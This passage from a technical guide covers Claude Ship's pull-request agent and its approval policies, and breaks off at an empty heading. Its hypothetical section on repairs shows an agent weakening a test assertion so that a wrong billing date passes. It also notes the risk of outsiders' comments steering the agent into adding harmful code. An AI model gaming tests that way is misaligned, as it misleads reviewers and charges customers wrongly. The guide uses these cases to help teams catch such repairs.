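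A repair can also lead to a merge indirectly. Suppose a colleague has approved the invoice fix, the developer has switched on auto-merge, and only a failing test is blocking the merge. GitHub will merge the pull request as soon as PR Steward gets the test to pass, possibly before anyone reads the repair. A team can prevent this by having GitHub discard approvals when new code arrives. The colleague then has to approve again after every repair, which restores some of the waiting PR Steward was supposed to remove.

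### Starting, directing and stopping PR Steward

Manual mode is a good place to begin because a developer who starts PR Steward herself with `@claude steward` expects new commits and is more likely to read them. But she still gets interrupted, because she has to notice the failed check and return to the pull request to ask for help.

Starting PR Steward automatically avoids the interruption, but it may then act on a comment before the author has had a chance to disagree. It could also fix something the author broke on purpose. For example, developers sometimes open a pull request with a failing test to demonstrate a bug, and PR Steward might make that test pass.

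Before turning on automatic start, a team can count how many of Claude's repairs in Manual mode its developers kept, edited or undid, and check which kinds of repair went wrong. If Claude handles failing tests well but often gets merge conflicts wrong, the team might stay in Manual mode longer.

A developer can direct the work by commenting `@claude` with an instruction. It helps to say what Claude should leave alone as well as what it should fix:

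```text
@claude fix the date calculation and don't change the tests
```

`@claude stop` makes PR Steward stop working on the pull request. Carvana, an American used-car retailer that is piloting the agent, says its teams can adapt how PR Steward suggests changes and organises feedback.

Individual developers could get similar help before Claude Ship. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic introduced `/autofix-pr`, a Claude Code command for branches already pushed. Claude then watched CI and the review comments, and pushed fixes until the checks passed. The newer `/ship` command starts earlier, with uncommitted changes.

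### What /ship does, in order

Osmani describes four steps for a branch that has no pull request yet:

1. Claude commits the developer's pending changes, creating a branch if necessary. It uses her session to write the commit message. It notifies her before it commits, and she can press Esc to abort.
2. Claude pushes the branch and opens a pull request as the developer.
3. Claude runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already reviewed the commit, and fixes the findings that it judges valid.
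4. Claude watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, conflicts and review comments. It stops early if someone merges or closes the pull request.

Since GitHub treats the developer as the author, she can't approve the pull request herself, even if Claude wrote every line of it. She should read the findings that Claude chose not to fix in the third step, because it may have dismissed a real fault.

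The watch runs in the developer's own session. If that session is on her laptop, Claude can't respond while the laptop is asleep, so a check that fails on Friday evening may stay broken until Monday. PR Steward runs in the cloud and doesn't have this problem.

The first step is the one that surprises people. Many developers choose which edits go into each commit, but `/ship` behaves as if the developer had typed `git add -A`, which selects every new, edited and deleted file except those the project tells Git to ignore. Osmani advises running `git status` first. On the invoice fix, the short version of that command might show this:

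```text
$ git status --short
 M checkout/discounts.py
 M invoices/due_date.py
 M tests/test_due_date.py
?? january_export.csv
```

`M` marks an edited file, and `??` marks a new one. The second and third files belong to the fix. The first is an unfinished experiment with discounts, and the last is a list of real customers that the developer used to reproduce the bug. `/ship` would put all four in the pull request.

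Before running `/ship`, she needs to move the customer list out of the repository and set the experiment aside with `git stash`. Committing only the two right files by hand wouldn't be enough, because the other two would still be pending when she ran `/ship`. If she notices the list only after the push, deleting it in a later commit still leaves it in the earlier one.

### Other options and /steward

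| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `/ship high` | Runs at high effort |
| `/ship` followed by a pull request's number | Works on that pull request |
| `/ship +my-lint-bot` | Also reads comments from the bot with that name |
| `/ship stop` | Ends the watch |
| `/steward` | Looks after a pull request that is already open |

`/steward` also runs in the developer's session. It seems best suited to a pull request that has been reviewed and has comments to address. If nobody has reviewed the code yet, `/ship` with the pull request's number is probably the better choice, because it includes a review.

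Developers whose team has PR Steward switched on should avoid using either command on the same pull request, because two agents could respond to the same failure and push different fixes.

### What /ship won't commit or read

`/ship` doesn't commit files whose names suggest they contain secrets, such as passwords or access keys. It also doesn't commit `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` or anything in the `.claude/` and `.github/` folders. A developer who wants to include any of these has to commit them herself before running the command.

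Those files and folders hold Claude's instructions, the approval policy and, in many projects, the definition of the CI checks. Keeping `/ship` away from them makes it harder for Claude to relax the rules that its own work has to pass. The protection is only partial, because projects often keep some test settings elsewhere, such as in `package.json` or `pytest.ini`. The limit on secrets goes by file names, so it may miss an access key that a developer pasted into `due_date.py` while testing.

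In a public repository, `/ship` doesn't commit anything for the developer. She has to commit her pending changes before it will open a pull request. If the pull request already exists, `/ship` works on it without including those changes. This restriction is sensible, since anyone could read a file she pushed by mistake.

By default, the command reads comments only from the developer who started it, the Claude GitHub App, and people with write access to the repository. This matters most in public repositories, where a stranger could otherwise write a comment telling Claude to add harmful code. An administrator should find out whether PR Steward has the same limit before turning it on for an open-source project.

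A developer can add other bots by name, as in the table above. Claude treats an added bot's comments as claims to check against the code, so it shouldn't make a change based on a comment alone. It's still best to add only bots whose comments the team trusts, since some bots repeat text that outsiders wrote.

### How a repair can go wrong

Anthropic's warnings about repairs are fairly general. In the launch announcement, the company cautions that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. In the documentation for Claude Approvals, it warns that a pull request can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it. It also tells teams to keep CI as a separate required check, because conditions in an approval policy can't depend on CI results.

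The examples below are hypothetical mistakes that an agent might make when its job is to get checks to pass and comments resolved. There seem to be no published figures on how often PR Steward makes such mistakes.

#### A weakened test

An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by changing the test. Suppose Claude responds to the finding about 30 February by capping every due date at the 28th. Invoices no longer crash in January, but one issued on 31 March now falls due on 28 April instead of 30 April. A test catches this, and Claude pushes a second repair:

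```diff
 def test_end_of_march():
-    assert due_date(date(2027, 3, 31)) == date(2027, 4, 30)
+    assert due_date(date(2027, 3, 31)).month == 4
```

The test now checks only that the due date is in April, so it passes, and the shop asks its customers to pay two days early. The pull request might have an accurate comment that Claude "updated the test to match the new date calculation", but a developer who reads only that comment could easily miss the problem.

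Claude could get the same result by skipping the test, deleting it or allowing a larger margin of error. It could also leave the test alone and have the code catch an error without fixing its cause.

Telling Claude never to edit tests would prevent some of this, but it would also rule out good repairs. In the original invoice fix, the old test was wrong. The developer has to get the correct date from a source other than the code, such as the shop's payment terms. If the new expected date is based only on what the code now returns, the test can't show whether the code is right.

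#### A badly resolved conflict

Suppose a colleague has given wholesale customers an extra month to pay by editing the lines that calculate the due date. Claude resolves the conflict by keeping only the developer's version. The end-of-month bug is gone, but wholesale customers have lost their extra month. CI will pass unless a test covers them, and the colleague may have no reason to look at this pull request.

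Once the branch includes the latest version of main, the colleague's lines appear in GitHub's list of changed files as deletions that the developer never intended. If Claude merged the main branch into her branch, she can also run `git show --remerge-diff` on the merge commit. This shows the conflict as Git found it alongside Claude's resolution, which is much easier to check than the finished file.

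#### A mistaken comment

Reviewers make mistakes too. A colleague might say that `issued.month % 12 + 1` is needlessly complicated and ask for `issued.month + 1`. The shorter version works from January to November, but in December it gives 13 as the month, and the shop can't issue any invoices. Without a test for December, nothing will fail until then.

Claude may notice that a review comment is wrong and leave the code as it is. A commit that changes working code when no check was failing suggests that Claude missed the problem. The author would probably object to such a comment, but PR Steward may act on it before she sees it. She can reduce this risk by answering doubtful comments quickly and telling Claude which ones to ignore.

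Claude can also get stuck in a loop in which it fixes one comment, the fix draws an objection in the next review, and the following commit changes the same lines again. The pull request mentioned earlier, which had more than fifty rounds of review overnight, shows how long this can continue. If the same few lines keep changing, the developer should stop the agent and decide herself how to write them.

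### What to check in each pushed commit

Wang quotes a rule of the Claude Code team, "You land it, you own it". A developer who lands, or merges, Claude's repair is therefore responsible for it. Claude's comment is a good place to start, but she also needs to read the changed lines.

| What the commit changes | What to check |
|---|---|
| A test | Does it still check as much as before? Does any new expected result come from the specification, or only from what the code returns? |
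| Code that made a test fail | Does the repair remove the cause, or just hide the error? |
| Lines with a merge conflict | Are both people's changes still there? |
| Code that a reviewer commented on | Was the reviewer right, including in unusual cases such as December? |
| Test settings or the list of libraries | Why does this repair need the change? Does CI still run the same checks? |
| Anything else | Does it belong in this pull request? |

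She should also reread the whole pull request before merging. In the weakened test example, capping the date at the 28th and loosening the test were separate commits, and each might look reasonable on its own. Reading them together makes it clear that Claude changed the test to accept a wrong date.

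## Writing an approval policy

When the developer is happy with Claude's repairs, someone still has to approve the pull request. Claude Approvals works out who from the rules in `.claude/approvals.yml`, which set how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it.

Most teams have never made these decisions. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*, the developer Daine Mawer (2026) observes that most teams' whole review policy is a GitHub setting that requires one approval. With that setting, a corrected typo needs the same approval as a change to what customers pay. Deciding which changes deserve more attention helps even a team that never lets Claude approve anything.

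### How Claude Approvals evaluates a pull request

Anthropic describes the evaluation as a short sequence:

1. Claude Approvals reads the policy on the repository's default branch.
2. It finds the rules that apply. A rule applies if it covers a file in the pull request and any condition attached to it is true.
3. If several rules apply, it takes the strictest verdict.
4. It counts the people who have approved, often including the author.
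5. It posts a check with the result and a comment with the reasons. If the policy allows it, Claude also submits an approving review.

The policy comes from the default branch, so a developer can't relax the rules for her own pull request by editing the policy file in it. Her edit takes effect only after it merges, and Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to the policy.

The check's title shows the developer what is missing. For example, "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)" means the change needs reviews from two people and has one.

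An approving review covers the whole pull request, so Claude can't approve only the harmless part of a change. According to KIberblick, Claude approves only if a rule allows it and every other rule that applies does too. It doesn't approve a change to a file that no rule covers.

### The parts of a rule

This policy for the online shop has one rule for documentation and one for billing, which the shop keeps in its `invoices` folder:

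```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve documentation, with one person responsible."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "Mistakes in billing cost customers money, so two people sign off."
    paths: ["invoices/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
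```

The line `mode: observe` starts the policy in observe mode, as Anthropic recommends. The rest of the file is a list of rules, and each rule can have these parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `purpose` | Explains why the rule exists |
| `paths` | Names the files that the rule covers |
| `verdict` | Sets what Claude may do (`claude`) and how many people the change needs (`seats`) |
| `advisory` | Keeps automatic Code Reviews running |
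| `if` | Limits the rule to pull requests that meet a condition |
| `override` | Appears to let a rule replace the result of others |

In `paths`, `docs/**` means everything in the `docs` folder and its subfolders, while `**` alone means every file in the repository.

The `claude` part of a verdict has three possible values. With `approves`, Claude may submit an approving review. With `comments`, Claude explains the result but leaves approval to people. `blocks` holds up the change, which might suit a folder that the team has frozen before a release.

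Claude's approval and the number of people are separate requirements. A rule with `claude: approves` and `seats: 2` would let Claude approve, but the change would still need two people.

The `advisory` line is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, automatic Code Review usually stops when the policy covers every file in a pull request, unless a matching rule names `claude/code_review`, according to *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post by ryanvale (2026) on a Taiwanese developer site. A team could therefore add a policy to make its reviews stricter and lose the automated review it already had.

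Even with that line, Claude could approve a page under the documentation rule above before Code Review has finished, or after Code Review has found a mistake. If the team wants Claude to wait for a review that finds no mistakes, it has to make that a condition of the rule.

`override` needs the most care. The strictest verdict normally wins, so an ordinary rule can only make a policy stricter for the files it covers. `override` is presumably meant for cases where a looser rule should win, such as when a team wants two people to approve every change but only one when Code Review passes. A badly written override could also remove a required human approval from changes to the billing code, so it is safer to leave `override` out of a first policy and to read Anthropic's reference on it before adding one.

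### Seats and the author's seat

Each seat takes one person. A colleague fills a seat by approving the pull request, but an author with write access to the repository fills one automatically. With `seats: 1`, no other person has to review that author's change.

Seats are for people, so a bot that opens a pull request doesn't fill one. Nor does an outside contributor without write access. The same number therefore has different effects depending on who opened the pull request:

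| Seats required | Author with write access | Author without write access | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `seats: 0` | Nobody else | Nobody else | Nobody |
| `seats: 1` | Nobody else | One person | One person |
| `seats: 2` | One other person | Two people | Two people |

Zero seats and one seat have the same effect for a developer on the team, but Anthropic warns that with `seats: 0`, a bot's pull request can merge without a person having looked at it.

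These numbers don't match GitHub's. GitHub counts approving reviews, and authors can't approve their own pull requests, so requiring one approval on GitHub means requiring one reviewer besides the author. The closest equivalent in a policy is `seats: 2`. A team that copies the 1 from its GitHub settings into `seats` would stop requiring a second person on every change its own developers make.

Letting the author count makes some sense when an agent writes the code, because the author can then be the first person to read it. According to Mawer, the Claude Code team aims for most changes to merge with at most one person involved. But the author counts even if she hasn't read the code, and the count doesn't show whether she has.

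This matters more with `/ship`, because the developer counts as the author of Claude's code and fills a seat. The seat depends on whose account opened the pull request, not on who wrote the code, so if a bot opened an identical pull request from its own account, `seats: 1` would require a person to approve it.

A team can exclude the author by replacing the number with a description of who may fill the seat. KIberblick gives this form:

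```yaml
seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the line requires one person who isn't an author of the pull request. For a developer's change, this has the same effect as `seats: 2`. For a bot's change, it requires one person instead of two, which may be better for a team that gets dozens of automated pull requests a week.

### Conditions and classifiers

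File paths are a crude guide to risk, because one change to a file might correct a comment while another adds a payment calculation. An `if` condition lets a rule depend on other facts that GitHub records about the pull request, or on classifier results.

| Name in a condition | What it contains | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `pr/diff_lines` | The number of lines changed | Add a person to very large changes |
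| `pr/authors` | Who opened the pull request | Add a person to changes from a new bot |
| `pr/base` | The branch it targets | Add a person to changes to a release branch |
| `claude/code_review` | The result of Code Review | Let Claude approve only after a good review |

A rule based on a fact, such as the number of lines changed, produces the same result every time and is easy for anyone to check, but that fact may be a poor measure of risk. A rule that lets Claude approve any change under 20 lines would have let the faulty invoice fix through. An author can also get under a size limit by splitting a large change into several small ones, and an agent can do this much faster than a person.

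Classifiers can answer questions that counting lines can't. Suppose the shop's function for rounding prices is in `shared/rounding.py`. The billing rule doesn't cover that file, but a mistake in it would put wrong amounts on invoices. The team could write a classifier with a question such as "Could this change alter what a customer pays?" A model answers the question for each pull request, and if the answer is yes, a rule that requires two people applies.

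The team writes the question in ordinary language and keeps it in the repository's `.claude/classifiers/` folder. Specific questions work better than ones like "Is this change risky?", where the answer depends on how the model interprets "risky" and two developers would probably disagree too.

`claude/code_review` works similarly, but uses the result of a full review. Mawer gives `claude/code_review = pass` as an example condition. This condition is more useful than Code Review's own check on GitHub, which is always neutral. Before relying on it, a team should find out which findings stop a review from passing, because a Nit about a variable name probably shouldn't be one of them.

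A classifier will sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly adds a person to the rounding change, someone spends a few minutes on an unnecessary review, but if it wrongly removes one, a billing error may reach customers. Mawer therefore recommends using classifiers only to add reviewers, particularly since the text an author writes can influence the answer. That is a good rule for a first policy. Claude Approvals will save less time under this rule, but the team can get much of that time back by letting Claude approve changes in harmless folders.

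A policy's conditions can't use CI results, so Claude might approve a pull request while tests are still running or after one has failed. CI therefore has to remain a separate required check on GitHub.

### Three pull requests under the shop's policy

The examples below use the two-rule policy above and assume that the team has moved it out of observe mode.

In the first pull request, a developer corrects the shop's payment terms in `docs/payment-terms.md`. Only the documentation rule applies. She has write access, so she fills the rule's one seat, and the rule lets Claude approve. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can count, and the correction can merge without another person reading it.

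In the second, she changes the calculation in `invoices/due_date.py` and updates the same documentation page, so both rules apply. The billing rule is stricter about Claude and about the number of people, so its requirements apply to the whole pull request. She counts as one of the two people required, and one other person has to approve.

The third comes from a bot that rebuilds the shop's reference pages every night. It changes only files in `docs`, which the rule allows Claude to approve. But the bot can't take the place of a person, so a person has to approve as well.

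| Pull request | Strictest verdict | Filled by the author | Who must still approve | May Claude approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, by a developer | `approves`, 1 seat | 1 of 1 | Nobody else | Yes |
| Documentation and billing, by a developer | `comments`, 2 seats | 1 of 2 | One other person | No |
| Documentation, by a bot | `approves`, 1 seat | 0 of 1 | One person | Yes |

The bot's pull request is the one most likely to go wrong. Claude's review could satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval, so the empty seat blocks the merge only if the team has also required the Claude Approvals check on GitHub. The team might reasonably decide that nobody needs to read automatically generated pages and set `seats: 0`. It should first check that `docs` contains only those pages, because the lower number would apply to every bot that edits the folder.

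The developer could get her documentation merged sooner by putting it in a separate pull request, which Claude could approve at once while the billing change waits for a colleague. Smaller pull requests are also easier to review. Splitting doesn't help anyone avoid the billing rule, because the rule covers any pull request with a file from `invoices`.

Suppose she edits the documentation along with `tests/test_due_date.py`, which neither rule covers. Claude won't approve the pull request, because it includes the test. But the only rule that applies requires one person, and she is that person. The policy therefore doesn't require a colleague, so GitHub's own settings have to require one.

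A rule that lists the shop's remaining folders by name, such as `checkout/**`, `shared/**` and `tests/**`, is safer than one for `**`. A `**` rule that requires two people on every change, like the one in Anthropic's example policy, would also cover the documentation. Because the strictest verdict wins, Claude would then never approve anything. With the list, someone has to add each new folder the team creates, but if they forget, Claude still can't approve changes there.

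### Sorting paths by the harm a bad change could do

To write rules for a whole repository, a team can go through its folders and ask of each one whether anyone would quickly notice if a bad change merged, and whether reverting the change would repair the damage. A broken page layout is obvious, and a revert fixes it. Reverting a bad change to the billing code corrects future invoices, but not the ones already sent.

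The shop might end up with something like this:

| Files | What a bad change could do | Seats | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Mislead a reader until someone corrects it | 1 | Approves |
| Sample data for tests | Make a test less useful | 1 | Approves after a good review |
| Layout of the shop's pages | Look wrong until a revert | 2 | Comments |
| Tests | Let later faults through unnoticed | 2 | Comments |
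| Billing and checkout | Charge customers the wrong amount | 2 | Comments |
| Login and customer data | Expose private information for good | 2 | Comments |
| Libraries from other developers | Bring in harmful or broken code | 2 | Comments |
| CI settings and agents' instructions | Weaken the checks on every later change | 2 | Comments |

The table has only one strict level, because a first policy should be easy to predict. If page layouts turn out not to need two people, the team can relax that rule later.

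The policy lists test fixtures, the prepared data that tests use, separately from the tests themselves because tests deserve more care. Weakening a single line of a test can hide a billing error. Anthropic suggests that changes to fixtures could need only one person's approval once Code Review passes.

KIberblick thinks Claude's approval may be suitable for dependency updates, which move a project to newer versions of the libraries it uses, but Mawer wants a person other than the author to approve them. Mawer's advice seems better for anything that runs in the live shop. An update might change a single version number in the pull request while bringing in thousands of lines that the pull request doesn't show. Bots also open many of these updates, so with zero seats no person would be involved. Claude's approval is probably enough for updates to a tool that only checks spelling in the documentation.

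Files that control agents or checks belong in the strictest group, even though many look like documentation. Osmani's list of rule-setting files that `/ship` won't commit is a good starting point. Without a rule, Claude Approvals protects only some of these files.

A team might define documentation as `**/*.md`, which matches every Markdown file. That includes `CLAUDE.md`, so Claude could approve changes to its own instructions. `docs/**` is safer, provided that the folder contains no agent instructions or scripts.

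A team can check its sorting against the old pull requests it collected to test Code Review, which it later had to revert or repair. If several of them changed files in the page layouts folder, that folder may be riskier than it looks. A folder without any failures isn't necessarily safe, especially if people have been reviewing it carefully.

History also shows how much time a lenient rule would save. Because the strictest verdict wins, the documentation rule helps only when a pull request changes nothing except documentation. This command uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, to count those among the last 200 merged pull requests:

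```text
gh pr list --state merged --limit 200 --json files \
  --jq '[.[] | select(all(.files[].path; startswith("docs/")))] | length'
```

Suppose 40 of the shop's last 200 pull requests changed documentation, but 28 of those also changed code. Claude could have approved only the other 12. If each would have taken a colleague five minutes to review, the rule would have saved an hour of reading. It might have saved many more hours of waiting if those pull requests usually sat in a queue until the next morning.

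### How a policy compares with CODEOWNERS and one approval

According to the documentation for Extra CODEOWNERS, a tool that lets apps approve in place of some code owners, GitHub's required number of approvals shows whether enough people have approved, while CODEOWNERS shows whether the right people have.

An approval policy can vary the number of approvals a pull request needs according to its files, its author or a classifier's output. It also specifies where Claude's approval is acceptable. The shop's policy restricts who can approve less than CODEOWNERS does, because any person can give any of the required approvals.

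Suppose the shop has one line in its CODEOWNERS file, which makes the payments team responsible for billing:

```text
/invoices/  @shop/payments
```

The next table shows who would have to approve each of the three pull requests if the shop relied on only one of these systems:

| Pull request | One approval on GitHub | CODEOWNERS | The shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, by a developer | Any one reviewer | Nobody | Nobody else |
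| Documentation and billing, by a developer | Any one reviewer | Someone on the payments team | Any one other person |
| Documentation, by a bot | Any one reviewer | Nobody | Any one person |

For the billing change, CODEOWNERS gives the best protection. Under the shop's policy, a designer who has never seen the invoice code could be the second approver. A more detailed policy could prevent this, since Anthropic's product page says that riskier changes can wait for people the team names. The CODEOWNERS line is still worth keeping because GitHub enforces it independently of Claude. The payments team would still have to approve the change if someone turned Claude Approvals off or made a mistake in the policy.

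The systems also handle overlapping rules differently. In CODEOWNERS, only the last matching line applies. If someone adds a line at the bottom that makes all developers responsible for every file, the payments team is no longer responsible for billing. In an approval policy, a broad rule at the bottom can't lower the requirement for billing unless it uses `override`. The typical mistake in a policy is therefore a rule that is too strict. People notice this because their pull requests get stuck, whereas a mistake in CODEOWNERS can go unnoticed for months.

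"One approval" no longer always means approval by a person, because AI tools can now approve pull requests. GitHub leaves Copilot's approvals off by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can turn them on for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. A policy for Claude can be more selective, allowing its approval in one folder and refusing it in another.

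The shop can use all three systems together, because GitHub merges a pull request only when it meets every requirement the team has set. If GitHub required one approval, Claude could still approve documentation changes without a colleague. If it required two, every documentation change would need a colleague as well as Claude, and a billing change would need two colleagues besides its author. A team that wants to save time with Claude Approvals should therefore keep the number of approvals GitHub requires low and put the stricter requirements in its policy and CODEOWNERS.

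## Trying a policy, enforcing it and closing its gaps

A policy can look sensible and still let the wrong pull request through, so a team should test it on real pull requests before Claude acts on it. Anthropic recommends adding the policy to one repository in observe mode and enforcing it once its results match the reviewers' decisions. The team then makes the Claude Approvals check required in GitHub.

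| Step | What to record | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose one repository | Code Review settings, required checks, approval rules and recent reverts | CI isn't a required check |
| 2. Add the policy in observe mode | Whether Code Review ran, and the title of the Claude Approvals check | An expected review doesn't run, or the policy file doesn't work |
| 3. Compare it with reviewers | Who the policy would require, and what the reviewer asked to change | The policy would have let through a change that a reviewer rightly held up |
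| 4. Enforce it | Every change Claude approves, and any later revert or incident | Claude approves a change that a careful reader would have refused, or reverts rise |
| 5. Require the check in GitHub | Whether GitHub blocks a test pull request that only the policy should hold | GitHub lets it merge |

Stopping means leaving the policy in observe mode, or putting it back there, until the team has found the cause.

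The first step doesn't need a policy file. In a trial plan that hadn't yet been run, ryanvale suggests saving the existing settings and leaving the human approvals and required checks alone during the trial. This makes sense because if the online shop changed its GitHub rules in the same week, it would struggle to work out why a review had gone missing.

### What observe mode still changes

The policy file needs the line `mode: observe` from the start, because a file without a `mode` line is enforced immediately. Even with that line, adding the file can change how the team's code is reviewed.

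Even in observe mode, the policy can stop automatic Code Reviews if no matching rule includes `claude/code_review`. A team could study Claude's decisions for a month without noticing that its reviewers no longer get the automated findings they relied on.

Searching the policy for `claude/code_review` isn't enough to rule this out. If the shop had put the `advisory` line only in its billing rule, the search would find it, but a pull request that changed only documentation would get no review. The team should open a small, non-draft pull request in each folder the policy covers, and another that changes files in two folders, then check whether a review starts on each. Automatic reviews skip drafts.

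When the name appears under `advisory`, reviews normally follow the team's existing settings, but in an `if` condition it may start a review when the pull request opens and again after every push. Those reviews cost money in observe mode, as do classifiers.

In observe mode, the Claude Approvals check usually ends with a neutral result, which GitHub counts as passing. A billing change that the policy would have held for a second person can therefore merge as before. The check's title begins with "(observe mode)" and gives the policy's decision, so the team should record the title as well as the result.

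According to ryanvale, some pull requests get a different result even in observe mode:

- If a pull request edits the policy or a classifier, the check may wait for a person, who can be the author. It fails if the edit breaks the file.
- If the policy on the default branch doesn't work, the check fails until someone repairs it.
- If the title is "Withheld", the check doesn't pass, and its summary gives the reason.
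- If a pull request targets a branch other than the default one, there is usually no check at all.

A waiting or failed check blocks a merge only if the team has already made it required.

### Comparing the policy with reviewers' decisions

During the trial, people review pull requests as usual. For each one, the team notes whose review the policy would have required, whether Claude could have approved it, and what the reviewer did. It also helps to record the policy version and the latest commit, because a later push can make the result out of date.

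The most useful comparison is between the changes that the policy would have let through without a colleague and the changes in which a colleague found a real mistake. Suppose the shop collects these results, all invented, from 200 pull requests in a month:

| What the policy would have done | Reviewer accepted the change as it was | Reviewer asked for a real correction |
|---|---|---|
| Let it merge without a colleague | 11 | 1 |
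| Required a colleague | 150 | 38 |

The most serious mismatch between the policy and the reviewers was the single pull request in the top right. It edited `docs/payment-terms.md` and gave customers 60 days to pay instead of 30. CI had nothing to test, and Code Review had no way to check which number was right. A colleague who works with the accounts department noticed the mistake.

The team can add a stricter rule for that page:

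```yaml
  - purpose: "Customers rely on the payment terms, so two people check them."
    paths: ["docs/payment-terms.md"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The strictest verdict wins, so the general documentation rule can stay as it is.

Reviewers accepted all 150 changes in the bottom left without a correction. Some were probably harmless, but reviewers may have skimmed others. Before using these changes as a reason to loosen other rules, the team should look at which folders they came from and whether any caused trouble later.

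A month without disagreements would also be weak evidence for a repository like this. If reviewers find no mistakes in *n* changes that the policy would let through, the 95 percent upper limit on the true share with mistakes is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 22 percent for 12 changes and about 5 percent for 60.

At 12 pull requests a month, the shop would need five months to collect 60. But its documentation rule depends only on file paths, so the team can apply it by hand to old pull requests and read what the reviewers wrote. Those reviewers also hadn't seen Claude's opinion. In observe mode, Claude posts its reasons on the pull request, and a reviewer who has read that Claude would approve may look less carefully.

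### Enforcing the policy

To enforce the policy, someone changes `mode: observe` to `mode: enforce` and merges the edit. The first enforced version can use `claude: comments` in every rule, so that Claude approves nothing and the policy only sets how many people must approve a change. The team can then check whether pull requests get stuck before letting Claude approve changes in one folder.

Wang says the Claude Code team aims for the minimum human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents, and that target suggests when to stop. A large team can watch those numbers, but the shop makes too few changes to spot a problem early that way. If it normally reverts 2 percent of its changes, the 12 that Claude might approve each month would produce about one revert every four months. Even if that rate doubled, the shop might not notice for a year.

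For the first month, someone should therefore read every merged change that Claude approved. At five minutes each, this takes an hour, which cancels out the reading time the documentation rule saves, but developers still have a shorter wait. If the reader finds a change they would have refused, the policy goes back to observe mode.

After a team goes back to observe mode, Claude's earlier approving reviews may still count on open pull requests, so someone should dismiss them. Classifiers can also keep running and costing money. To end the trial completely, an Owner has to turn off Claude Approvals, and the team should then check that automatic Code Reviews run as they did before.

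### Making the check required

After enforcement begins, GitHub still doesn't wait for the people named in the policy unless the check is required. Until it is, the repository may be less safe than before the trial, because Claude's approval can count towards GitHub's rules while an empty seat doesn't block a merge. For example, the nightly bot's documentation changes could merge without approval from the person the policy requires.

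The team can avoid this by making the check required shortly before enforcing the policy. In observe mode the neutral result passes, so most work continues as usual. The requirement takes effect as soon as someone switches the policy to `enforce`.

The requirement should apply only to the default branch. GitHub blocks a merge until every required check reports, and pull requests to other branches usually don't get this check. If an Owner later turns off Claude Approvals, the missing check could block every merge until an administrator removes the requirement. Before removing it, the administrator should make sure GitHub's own rules still require a person's approval wherever the policy did.

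The bot's documentation change is also a good final test. Claude's review satisfies GitHub's approval rule, so once CI passes, only the required check can block the merge. A developer without administrator rights should try to merge it, because GitHub may let administrators bypass the rules.

### How a change can merge with only its author looking

Anthropic lists four cases in the documentation for Claude Approvals. In the second, a bot's change can merge without anyone looking at it.

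| How the change gets through | Setting that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| GitHub doesn't require the Claude Approvals check | Make the check required and enforce the policy |
| The policy asks for nobody besides the author | Use `seats: 2`, or a seat that excludes the author |
| GitHub requires one approval and counts Claude's | Require a review from code owners or from a team of people |
| Claude approves without any Code Review having run | Let Claude approve only when Code Review passes |

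Each setting closes only one gap. Even if a team requires the check and has Claude wait for Code Review, with `seats: 1` its developers can still merge changes that no colleague has seen. The team may want this for documentation, but it should choose it deliberately.

#### When GitHub counts Claude's approval

In its course for engineering teams, Anthropic warns that requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's review. It recommends requiring a review from code owners instead. GitHub's *About protected branches* confirms that a team can require approval from a designated code owner as well as from people with write access in general.

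Owners listed in CODEOWNERS can block a merge only if an administrator has turned on the GitHub setting that requires code owners' reviews. *Repo safety*, a guide from the coding-agent company Charlie Labs, adds that a team listed in the file must be visible and have write access. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. The team should have at least two members, because authors can't approve their own changes.

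Charlie Labs mainly recommends a ruleset, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, that requires approval from a team of the people allowed to approve pull requests. Classic branch protection can't directly require a particular team's approval, so repositories that use it need CODEOWNERS.

For the shop, CODEOWNERS is the better choice in either case. If a person had to approve every change, Claude's approval wouldn't save anyone a review. With CODEOWNERS, the payments team has to approve billing changes, but changes to a documentation page without an owner can still merge on Claude's approval.

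#### When Claude approves without a review

A rule with `claude: approves` doesn't start Code Review, so Claude can approve a page that no person or agent has checked for mistakes. Requiring a Code Review pass for approval closes this gap.

The team also needs to decide what happens when the review doesn't pass. A rule stops applying when its condition is false, so if the shop's only documentation rule had this condition, a page that failed its review might be left without any rule. Claude wouldn't approve the page, but the policy wouldn't require a colleague to approve it either. The team can test this in observe mode by opening a pull request with a deliberate mistake and reading the title of the check.

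### Mawer's objection to the starter policy

Mawer calls the design of Claude Approvals decent and accepts that letting Claude approve typo fixes could save hours of work. But he objects to the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup instructions, which lets Claude approve a change once Code Review passes. The change then needs only one person, who can be the author.

Mawer tried the policy on a real repository. Almost every change to an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could have merged without anyone but its author looking at it.

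This result measures what the policy allows, not whether any of those changes were harmful. It follows fairly directly from a policy that treats most files alike, and a repository with required code owners would have stopped some of the merges. Still, a small edit to one of the files Mawer picked out can affect every later change, and a new user could easily miss that the starter policy leaves those files open.

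Anthropic's documentation describes the four gaps above. The example policy on the main page for Claude Approvals is much stricter than the starter policy. The example policy requires two people on every change, doesn't let Claude approve, and starts in observe mode.

Mawer and Anthropic therefore mostly agree about how the product works. They disagree about what to offer new users first, and Mawer has the stronger case, because people often copy a starter file before they read the warnings. A team is better off starting with the strict example and loosening it one folder at a time. Mawer would loosen it only for narrow, low-risk paths, and would still have someone other than the author review all code.

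### Files that need their own rule

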